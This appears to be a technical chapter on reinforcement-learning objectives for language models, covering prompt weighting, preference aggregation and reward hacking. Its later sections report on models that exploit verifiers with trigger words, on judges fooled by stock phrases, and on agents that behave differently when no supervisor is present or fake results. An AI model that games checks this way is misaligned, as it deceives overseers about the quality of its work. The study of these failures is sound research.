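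When a product makes several attempts at each task, the developer can still use the mean by treating the whole procedure as the policy. If a program samples ten answers, runs a perfect checker and submits one that passes, its policy value is the model's pass@10. With an imperfect checker, the policy value is the lower score that users would see. A designer who wants ten different logos can treat the set of ten as one answer, so that the reward can include how much the logos differ.

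## Whose prompts and whose preferences the average reflects

A policy's value depends on both the policy and the distribution of prompts. Suppose model A correctly answers 90 per cent of school arithmetic questions and 30 per cent of tax law questions, while model B correctly answers 75 and 60 per cent respectively.

| Share of arithmetic questions | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
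| 67% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.675 |

A ranks first if more than two thirds of the questions are arithmetic, and B ranks first otherwise. On a benchmark with 800 arithmetic questions and 200 tax questions, averaging over all questions puts A ahead, but averaging the two subject scores puts B ahead. If one model were better at both subjects, it would rank first for any mix. A reader who has the separate scores can calculate each model's value for their own mix of questions.

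### How training weights prompts

The gradient of J(π) is the average of ∇p(x) over the prompt distribution. A prompt that appears twice in the training data therefore counts double, and raising a success probability from 0.01 to 0.02 increases J(π) as much as raising it from 0.90 to 0.91.

Many training programs weight prompts differently. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1, several common algorithms climb an objective of the form

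J<sub>h</sub> = E<sub>x∼ρ</sub> [ h(p(x)) ]

where h is an increasing function. By the chain rule, the gradient is the average of h′(p(x)) ∇p(x), so the slope h′ is the weight that a prompt gets at its current success probability.

For REINFORCE, h(p) = p and the weight is always 1. Rejection sampling draws several answers, keeps the correct ones and averages the update over those. REINFORCE would divide the same sum by the total number of answers, so the rejection sampling update is larger by a factor of roughly 1/p, the slope of log p. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. For a success probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

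These weights apply when the program samples very many answers per prompt. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for small groups, which produces the last two columns.

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Eight answers, p = 0.9 | Eight answers, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1.1 | 100 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

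Only the ratio between weights matters, because multiplying them all by the same number only changes the size of the training steps. With many answers per prompt, GRPO weights the hard prompt three times as heavily as the easy one. With eight answers, the two weights are nearly equal, because 92 per cent of the groups for the hard prompt contain no correct answer and produce no update. GRPO's weights are also symmetric, so a prompt solved 99 per cent of the time gets the same weight as one solved 1 per cent of the time.

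The choice of h can change which policy is best. Suppose two prompts are equally common. One policy solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, and another with probabilities 0.6 and 0.25.

| Average of | Policy with 0.9 and 0.01 | Policy with 0.6 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.455 | 0.425 |
| log p | −2.36 | −0.95 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1.35 | 1.41 |

The first policy has the higher policy value, but the second is better on both of the other objectives. A program that correctly optimizes either of those objectives could therefore lower the policy value.

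### Expected reward as the first term of a series

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that developers should train a reasoning model to maximise log p(x), where p(x) is its probability of answering prompt x correctly, rather than expected reward. Developers normally train image classifiers in this way, by maximising the log-probability of the correct label. For a reasoning model, nobody can compute the gradient of p(x) directly because the model samples a long text before it answers. According to the paper, developers turned to expected reward as a workaround.

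The two objectives are closely related. For any u from 0 up to but not including 1,

log(1 − u) = −( u + u<sup>2</sup>/2 + u<sup>3</sup>/3 + … )

Setting u = 1 − p gives

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>/2 − (1 − p)<sup>3</sup>/3 − …

The first term is p − 1, the expected reward minus a constant. The later terms contain (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, the probability that k answers in a row are all wrong, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking slopes on both sides gives

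1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + …

where the 1 is the weight from expected reward. At p = 0.9, it supplies 1 of a total of 1.11, so expected reward is a close approximation. At p = 0.01, it supplies 1 of 100.

The paper's method, MaxRL, samples N answers to a prompt and averages the update over the K correct ones, as rejection sampling does. If K is zero, it skips the prompt. The average update is ∇p/p times the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. This product equals the first N terms of the series. Extra answers only reduce the noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p. The working version subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which gives an answer with reward r an advantage of (r − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. This version covers N − 1 terms.

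The researchers first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also maximise log p exactly. A network with random initial weights was right about once in 1,000 attempts, and training on expected reward barely improved it. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL performed almost as well as exact log-likelihood training.

They then trained a model with 3 million parameters to navigate mazes, and a language model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K arithmetic problems. Both runs used 128 answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

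| Training objective | Mazes, 1 attempt | Mazes, 256 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | not in this comparison | not in this comparison | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| Pass@16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

The columns for one attempt are estimates of the policy value, so on GSM8K, MaxRL reached a higher policy value than training on expected reward, which maximises policy value directly. The models trained with GRPO or on expected reward peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

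The gains were smaller for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with 16 answers per prompt. Its final answer to each problem was the most frequent of thousands of sampled answers. On MATH-500, this answer was right 74.0 per cent of the time after MaxRL and 72.4 per cent after GRPO. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the figures were 14.0 and 7.0 per cent. On AIME 2025, they were 26.7 and 23.3 per cent, a difference of one problem.

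### A fixed reward budget for each prompt

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same weights in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, while studying why training so often stops improving early. Their method gives each prompt a total reward of 1 and divides it among the correct answers. If one answer in eight is correct, it receives the whole reward and has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If seven are correct, each receives 1/7 and has an advantage of 1/7 − 1/8, or about 0.018. With rewards of 0 and 1, these advantages equal MaxRL's divided by the group size, so the two objectives differ only in scale.

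Jia and colleagues added the budget to six existing training methods for an 8-billion-parameter model. Average scores over five tests rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points. GRPO's rose most, from 59.9 to 66.5 per cent. Much of the improvement came from small tests. GRPO's ten-point gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are each equivalent to three problems.

The models' outputs generally became less random with the budget, even as accuracy rose. In a separate experiment, the researchers added an entropy bonus for only the first 500 training steps. The bonus made the outputs more random while it lasted but did not improve final accuracy. At least in these runs, changing the weights of prompts helped more than adding randomness did.

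### Graded rewards

MaxRL needs a reward of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a pass mark. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the probability that the reward exceeds a pass mark τ, averaged over all τ from 0 to 1. The paper's method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead.

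Suppose a policy earns 0.2 in 90 per cent of its runs and 1 in the other 10 per cent. It clears pass marks below 0.2 in every run and those above 0.2 in 10 per cent of runs, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With the logarithm, improvements at the higher pass marks count ten times as much as improvements at the lower ones.

In training, the answers that clear a pass mark share the credit for it equally. If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, each gets 0.2/4 = 0.05 for the marks up to 0.2, and the best one also gets 0.8 for the marks that only it clears. The best answer therefore gets 0.85 in total, which is 17 times the credit of each of the others, although its reward is only five times as high.

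This made a large difference when Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up programs. The reward was the speed-up factor, or 0 if the new program gave wrong results, so copying the original program received a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of attempts were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or on plain expected reward learned to copy. More than 98 per cent of their programs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1.

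The TailRL model made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92, so copying was a poor result even by expected reward. The methods that aimed at expected reward got stuck at copying. The best of TailRL's 1,024 attempts at a new problem ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO. Each method had only one pass through the data, and TailRL was still improving at the end.

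When the task was to click the right place in a screenshot, models trained with TailRL and models trained on plain expected reward had similar accuracy with one attempt. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 8 attempts to match what the model trained on expected reward achieved with 1,024.

### Whether any weighting is better in principle

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity. With one prompt, raising p raises every increasing h(p), so all the objectives are equivalent. With many prompts, if the model is flexible enough to answer all of them correctly, the policy that does so maximises every J<sub>h</sub>. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard losses for training classifiers. The two losses give similar results with enough data, and neither is best for every task.

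Their argument concerns where training would end if it found the best possible policy. They acknowledge that h may affect how training gets there, and that this effect is hard to predict with many prompts. In the later experiments, where models had limited capacity and training time, the logarithm often led to a higher average success rate. This supports training on log p, but a developer who does so can still report the average of p. The result doesn't make the average of log p a better measure of the finished model. That average is minus infinity if there is even one prompt that the model has no chance of solving, however well it does on the rest.

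### Pooling the comparisons of people who disagree

When a reward model supplies the score, the policy value also depends on the people whose comparisons trained it. Training programs usually pool these comparisons without recording who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

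Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Sixty per cent of users rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most users prefer A to B and most also prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the scoring rule, which can fail to choose an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative.

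*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the Borda result. The best-fitting scores predict each answer's average win rate exactly. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the last column. But the scores can still be wrong about a particular pair. In the example, the best-fitting score for B is about 0.3 above that for A, which implies that 58 per cent of users prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

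The result also depends on which answers people compared. If C had not been in the data, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Language models often write many near-copies of one answer, so how often an answer appears can affect the scores of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

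B could be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of users rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, and that critics object to the blandness this can produce. The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who rank A first pretended to like B least, the averages would become 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A would win.

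The proofs assume unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores with one set of weights, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a simple reward model, one that adds up weighted features of the answer, can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does without scores. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer, at least half the time, to those of any other policy. In the example, that policy always writes A. If a third of users rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can represent this cycle, but Nash learning can handle it with a policy that writes each answer a third of the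 time.

### How strongly people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from poorer families. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 0 points to everyone, while mentioning it is worth −1 to each of the 80 per cent of users with high incomes and 10 to each of the others. Mentioning it is then worth an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention it a lower score.

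More data of the same kind can't fix this. If the grant were worth only 1 point to the poorer students, mentioning it would lose 0.6 points on average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that pooling does rank answers by average benefit if people's individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as with ordinary random error.

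The researchers measured the effect of pooling using data from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of the data, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and scoring | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
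|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled, with a range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Pooled, with a range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the paper's method, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Answers on which the two kinds of annotator would disagree get a wide distribution, even though the comparisons aren't labelled by kind of annotator. Using the first percentile as the score penalises these answers. This cut the failures by more than half compared with using the average, and agreement on helpfulness stayed the same. The two halves followed different instructions, so the experiment shows that pooling can hide a conflict but is weaker evidence of how much ordinary users disagree.

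### A constant for each prompt

The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores can also differ from prompt to prompt. The training loss that Halpern and colleagues set out only compares two answers to the same prompt, so the scores would fit the data equally well if every score for one prompt were 5 points higher and the scores for another were unchanged.

The constants cancel when two policies answer the same prompts, because both averages rise by the same amount, but not when the prompts differ. If 20 per cent of one model's test prompts come with the extra 5 points and 50 per cent of another's do, the second model's average is 1.5 points higher even if the answers are equally good. So average scores from a reward model are comparable only on the same mix of prompts, whereas a verifier's 1 at least means "correct" on every prompt.

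### Keeping groups apart

Several methods train separate reward models for different groups of users. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method learns a mixture of reward models from the comparisons and trains the policy to maximise the score of the worst-off group. They report that it worked for GPT-2 and for a model with 7 billion parameters.

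Suppose separate reward models score two answers for a majority of 80 per cent and a minority of 20 per cent.

| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average by share of users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

A is better when judged by the average score, but B is better when judged by the worst-off group's score. B would also have the higher average if the majority made up less than about 55 per cent of users, so the average depends on the mix of users just as it depends on the mix of prompts.

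The undetermined constants can change whether A or B wins on the lowest score. Adding 1 to both of the minority's scores fits its comparisons equally well and leaves the averages in the same order, but the lower scores become 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so A now wins on both measures. Anyone who maximises the lowest score therefore has to decide what zero means for each group, because the comparisons don't determine it. *MPO* (2025) reports that such training is also unstable, because it has to balance competing objectives, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

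Other methods differ mainly in how they form the groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) clusters users by the answers they preferred and trains one reward model per cluster, so that the majority's comparisons can't outweigh the minority's. The clusters overlapped considerably, because the groups differed more in the style they liked than in the content. *PAFO* (2026) uses known group labels. It trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons, then continues training a copy on each minority's data, so a small group benefits from what the model learned from the rest.

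*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each annotator a personal reward function, which is a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, and doesn't use fixed groups. If one shared function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a person's weights might be 0.7 and 0.3. The method learns the shared functions and everyone's weights together.

How developers collect comparisons also limits what any of these methods can learn. If each person makes only one comparison and the result is an even split, nobody can tell whether the users are indifferent or divided into two camps with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, under some conditions on how preferences vary. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a limited budget for human feedback among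 different types of user. The developer has to state in advance how much each type's interests should count.

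## When the reward differs from what users want

The reward used in training is a proxy for what people want from a model. A set of unit tests stands in for working software, and a reward model stands in for a reader. Write r<sub>P</sub> for this proxy reward and r<sub>I</sub> for the intended reward, the score that would state exactly what users want. Where users disagree, somebody first has to decide whose wishes r<sub>I</sub> expresses. Every policy then has two values:

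J<sub>P</sub>(π) = E<sub>x∼ρ, y∼π</sub> [ r<sub>P</sub>(x, y) ] and J<sub>I</sub>(π) = E<sub>x∼ρ, y∼π</sub> [ r<sub>I</sub>(x, y) ]

where y is the policy's answer to prompt x. Subtracting one from the other gives

J<sub>P</sub>(π) − J<sub>I</sub>(π) = E<sub>x∼ρ, y∼π</sub> [ r<sub>P</sub>(x, y) − r<sub>I</sub>(x, y) ]

The gap is the average scoring error on the policy's own outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the gap can change even if the scoring rule stays the same.

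Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's outputs score 1 but deserve 0, and the rest score 0.6 and deserve 0.6. Training raises the probability of the highest-scoring outputs.

| Share of overrated outputs | Proxy value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.604 | 0.594 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

A developer who inspected 100 random outputs before training would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors. During training, the developer's chart shows the proxy value rising steadily, while the intended value falls to zero.

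### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy value can never lower the intended one. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J<sub>P</sub>(π) < J<sub>P</sub>(π′) and J<sub>I</sub>(π) > J<sub>I</sub>(π′)

Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ from it only slightly. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, they rank all its policies in the same order, unless one is trivial and gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing else about how actions lead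 to new states.

The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is linear. Let F<sub>π</sub>(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if later rewards are. Then

J(π) = Σ r(s, a) × F<sub>π</sub>(s, a)

so both values are weighted sums of the same counts. For written answers, one can see the consequence by mixing policies. Suppose a prompt has a good, a middling and a bad answer, with intended rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy gives them 1, 0.9 and 0, so it ranks the answers correctly.

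| Policy | Proxy value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middling answer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Good answer 70% of the time, bad answer 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two rewards rank some policies differently. Under the intended reward, a mixture of good and bad answers has the same value as the middling answer when 50 per cent of the answers are good, but under the proxy the share must be 90 per cent. For any share in between, the mixture is better than the middling answer under the intended reward and worse under the proxy. This conflict disappears only if the proxy also gives the middling answer 0.5. For a single prompt, a safe proxy must therefore be the intended reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

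Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open set. For finite sets, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any intended reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the intended reward does. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

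A real language model falls between these cases. It has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent contain no open set in the theorem's sense. Skalse and colleagues show by example that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets of this kind and fails for others. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never move from the better one to the worse one. The researchers call their own definition arguably too strict.

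*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the intended reward on a base policy's outputs, and training counts as reward hacking only if the trained policy has a lower intended value than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to guarantee that, under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward never does worse than the reference policy on the intended reward.

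### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two values diverge. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

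The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score followed

- d × (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing the answer
- d × (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

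Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

Random noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises by only half a point on average for each extra point on the proxy, but it never declines. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy overrating answers more and more as optimisation continues.

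The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to models trained directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the intended rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in intended reward is at most

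σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the rest. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37 per cent.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as √log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The practical advice is to let the permitted divergence grow with log M. The researchers found each peak using gold scores, which a developer with only the proxy doesn't have.

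### Why a weaker penalty makes errors worse

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much reward a policy can gain under a KL penalty with weight β. As explained earlier, the best policy π for a reward r satisfies r(y) = β log π(y) − β log π<sub>ref</sub>(y) + β log Z. Averaging this equation over π's outputs, averaging it again over those of π<sub>ref</sub>, and subtracting gives

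J(π) − J(π<sub>ref</sub>) = β × [ KL( π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub> ) + KL( π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π ) ]

This is an exact limit on the gain for each β, and a developer can estimate it before training by scoring the reference model's outputs.

The same equation shows what scoring errors do. Let N(y) = r<sub>P</sub>(y) − r<sub>I</sub>(y) be the error on answer y. Then

π<sub>P</sub>(y) is proportional to π<sub>I</sub>(y) × e<sup>N(y)/β</sup>

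where π<sub>P</sub> and π<sub>I</sub> are the best policies for the proxy and the intended reward. An answer with an error of 1 becomes e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 times as likely, relative to correctly scored ones, when β = 0.2, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. For the example with 1 per cent overrated outputs, this gives the following:

| β | Overrated share after training | Proxy value | Intended value | Intended value if trained on the intended reward |
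|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.597 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.742 | 0.387 | 0.600 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 0.987 | 0.019 | 0.600 |

The weights e<sup>N/β</sup> grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues summarise their result by saying that the loss does too, but the loss levels off once the model almost always gives overrated answers. In the table, the loss can't exceed 0.6.

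They also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the typical scoring error on the reference model's outputs. But if scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant can be as large as 10 × e<sup>20</sup>, or nearly 5 billion. Accurate scores on the reference model's outputs therefore guarantee very little about a policy that produces very different outputs.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

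These results describe the best policy under a given penalty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead study how the policy changes during training, and conclude in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that many scoring errors have little effect. If each answer has its own logit, that logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, as in the two-token example.

A reward error on a bad answer is usually harmless if the answer still scores below the policy's average, because the answer's advantage stays negative. An error on a very rare answer is also harmless for a while, because the answer's low probability keeps its logit almost constant. Suppose there are only two answers, one that scores 1 but deserves 0 and one that correctly scores 0.6. With exact gradients, the overrated answer eventually takes over whether it starts at a probability of 1 per cent or 0.1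 per cent, but it takes about nine times as long to reach one half when it starts at 0.1 per cent.

Some errors in the proxy reward, surprisingly, speed up progress. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for the best answer, which has a probability of 0.001, 0.8 for a mediocre answer, which has a probability of 0.1, and −1 for all the others. The policy's average reward is about −0.82. With correct rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises at 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 and the best answer's at 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.002, so training first pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer. Once the policy produces almost nothing else, the gradient nearly vanishes, which slows progress towards the best answer. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer has a positive advantage, so training moves the policy towards it from the start.

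Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved in this way can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough, but the relative saving they guarantee is modest. If the best answer starts with probability p, they show that the slow route takes time of at least order p<sup>−14/13</sup> and the fast one at most order p<sup>−1</sup>. For a probability of one in a million, that is a factor of about three, ignoring constants. The same mechanism can also do harm, because a bad answer with a middling proxy score can delay training even when the best answer still scores highest.

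These proofs cover a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues therefore also trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the intended reward. Researchers usually assess a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues' version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answers all score below the policy's current average. This version was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would raise the intended value most. But its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure is a reliable way to choose a reward model.

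Another experiment tested partial credit, using prompts that each set two requirements for the answer (starting with a verb, for example, could be one). When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. But partial credit succeeded on some unequal pairs where the stricter reward failed, so the model's initial probabilities of meeting each requirement don't alone determine which scheme works.

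### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Verifiers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of correct ones, at random. Then

J<sub>P</sub>(π) = f + (1 − f − m) × J<sub>I</sub>(π)

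With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time has a proxy value of 0.52, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time has 0.66. As long as f + m is below 1, the proxy is the intended reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. By the argument from mixtures, training can't exploit such a proxy. But learning is slower because the differences in reward between answers are smaller.

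Experiments partly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions still scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. But Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

Errors that depend on something the model can write are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, made a checker for arithmetic problems accept any answer containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. When the checker accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Such a trigger gives no advantage to a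 model that is already right more than half the time. The damage depended on how often the model initially wrote the trigger, multiplied by the advantage it gained from doing so. The same product sets the growth rate in Shang's analysis.

Checkers in real use have errors of both kinds. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report these rates:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
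|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| A language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Fixed rules mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2, while unit tests tend to fail by accepting incorrect code. On 28.5 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models that act as judges can be even easier to fool. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted 81 per cent of answers that consisted only of a symbol or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". When a policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94 per cent of its outputs became that phrase.

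Error rates measured before training can also be too low. The survey cites a verifier that correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. The choice of which errors to repair also makes a large difference. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two corrections that removed the same number of errors from a verifier, and the true accuracy of the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points.

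Some exploits earn the same reward as a correct answer. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace every digit of a number according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. A fully correct answer and one that got only the last pair right both scored 1. If a GRPO group contained only these two kinds of answer, every advantage was zero, so training on that group did not favor the correct one.

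### Agents that collect the wrong reward

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports this problem from reinforcement learning with its own verifier. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the results, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a general style check stopped this exploit in later runs.

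Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, recreated the problem in small grid worlds presented as text. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designer intended. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make dry plants look watered. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can earn rewards by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

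| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5 14B, after training | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

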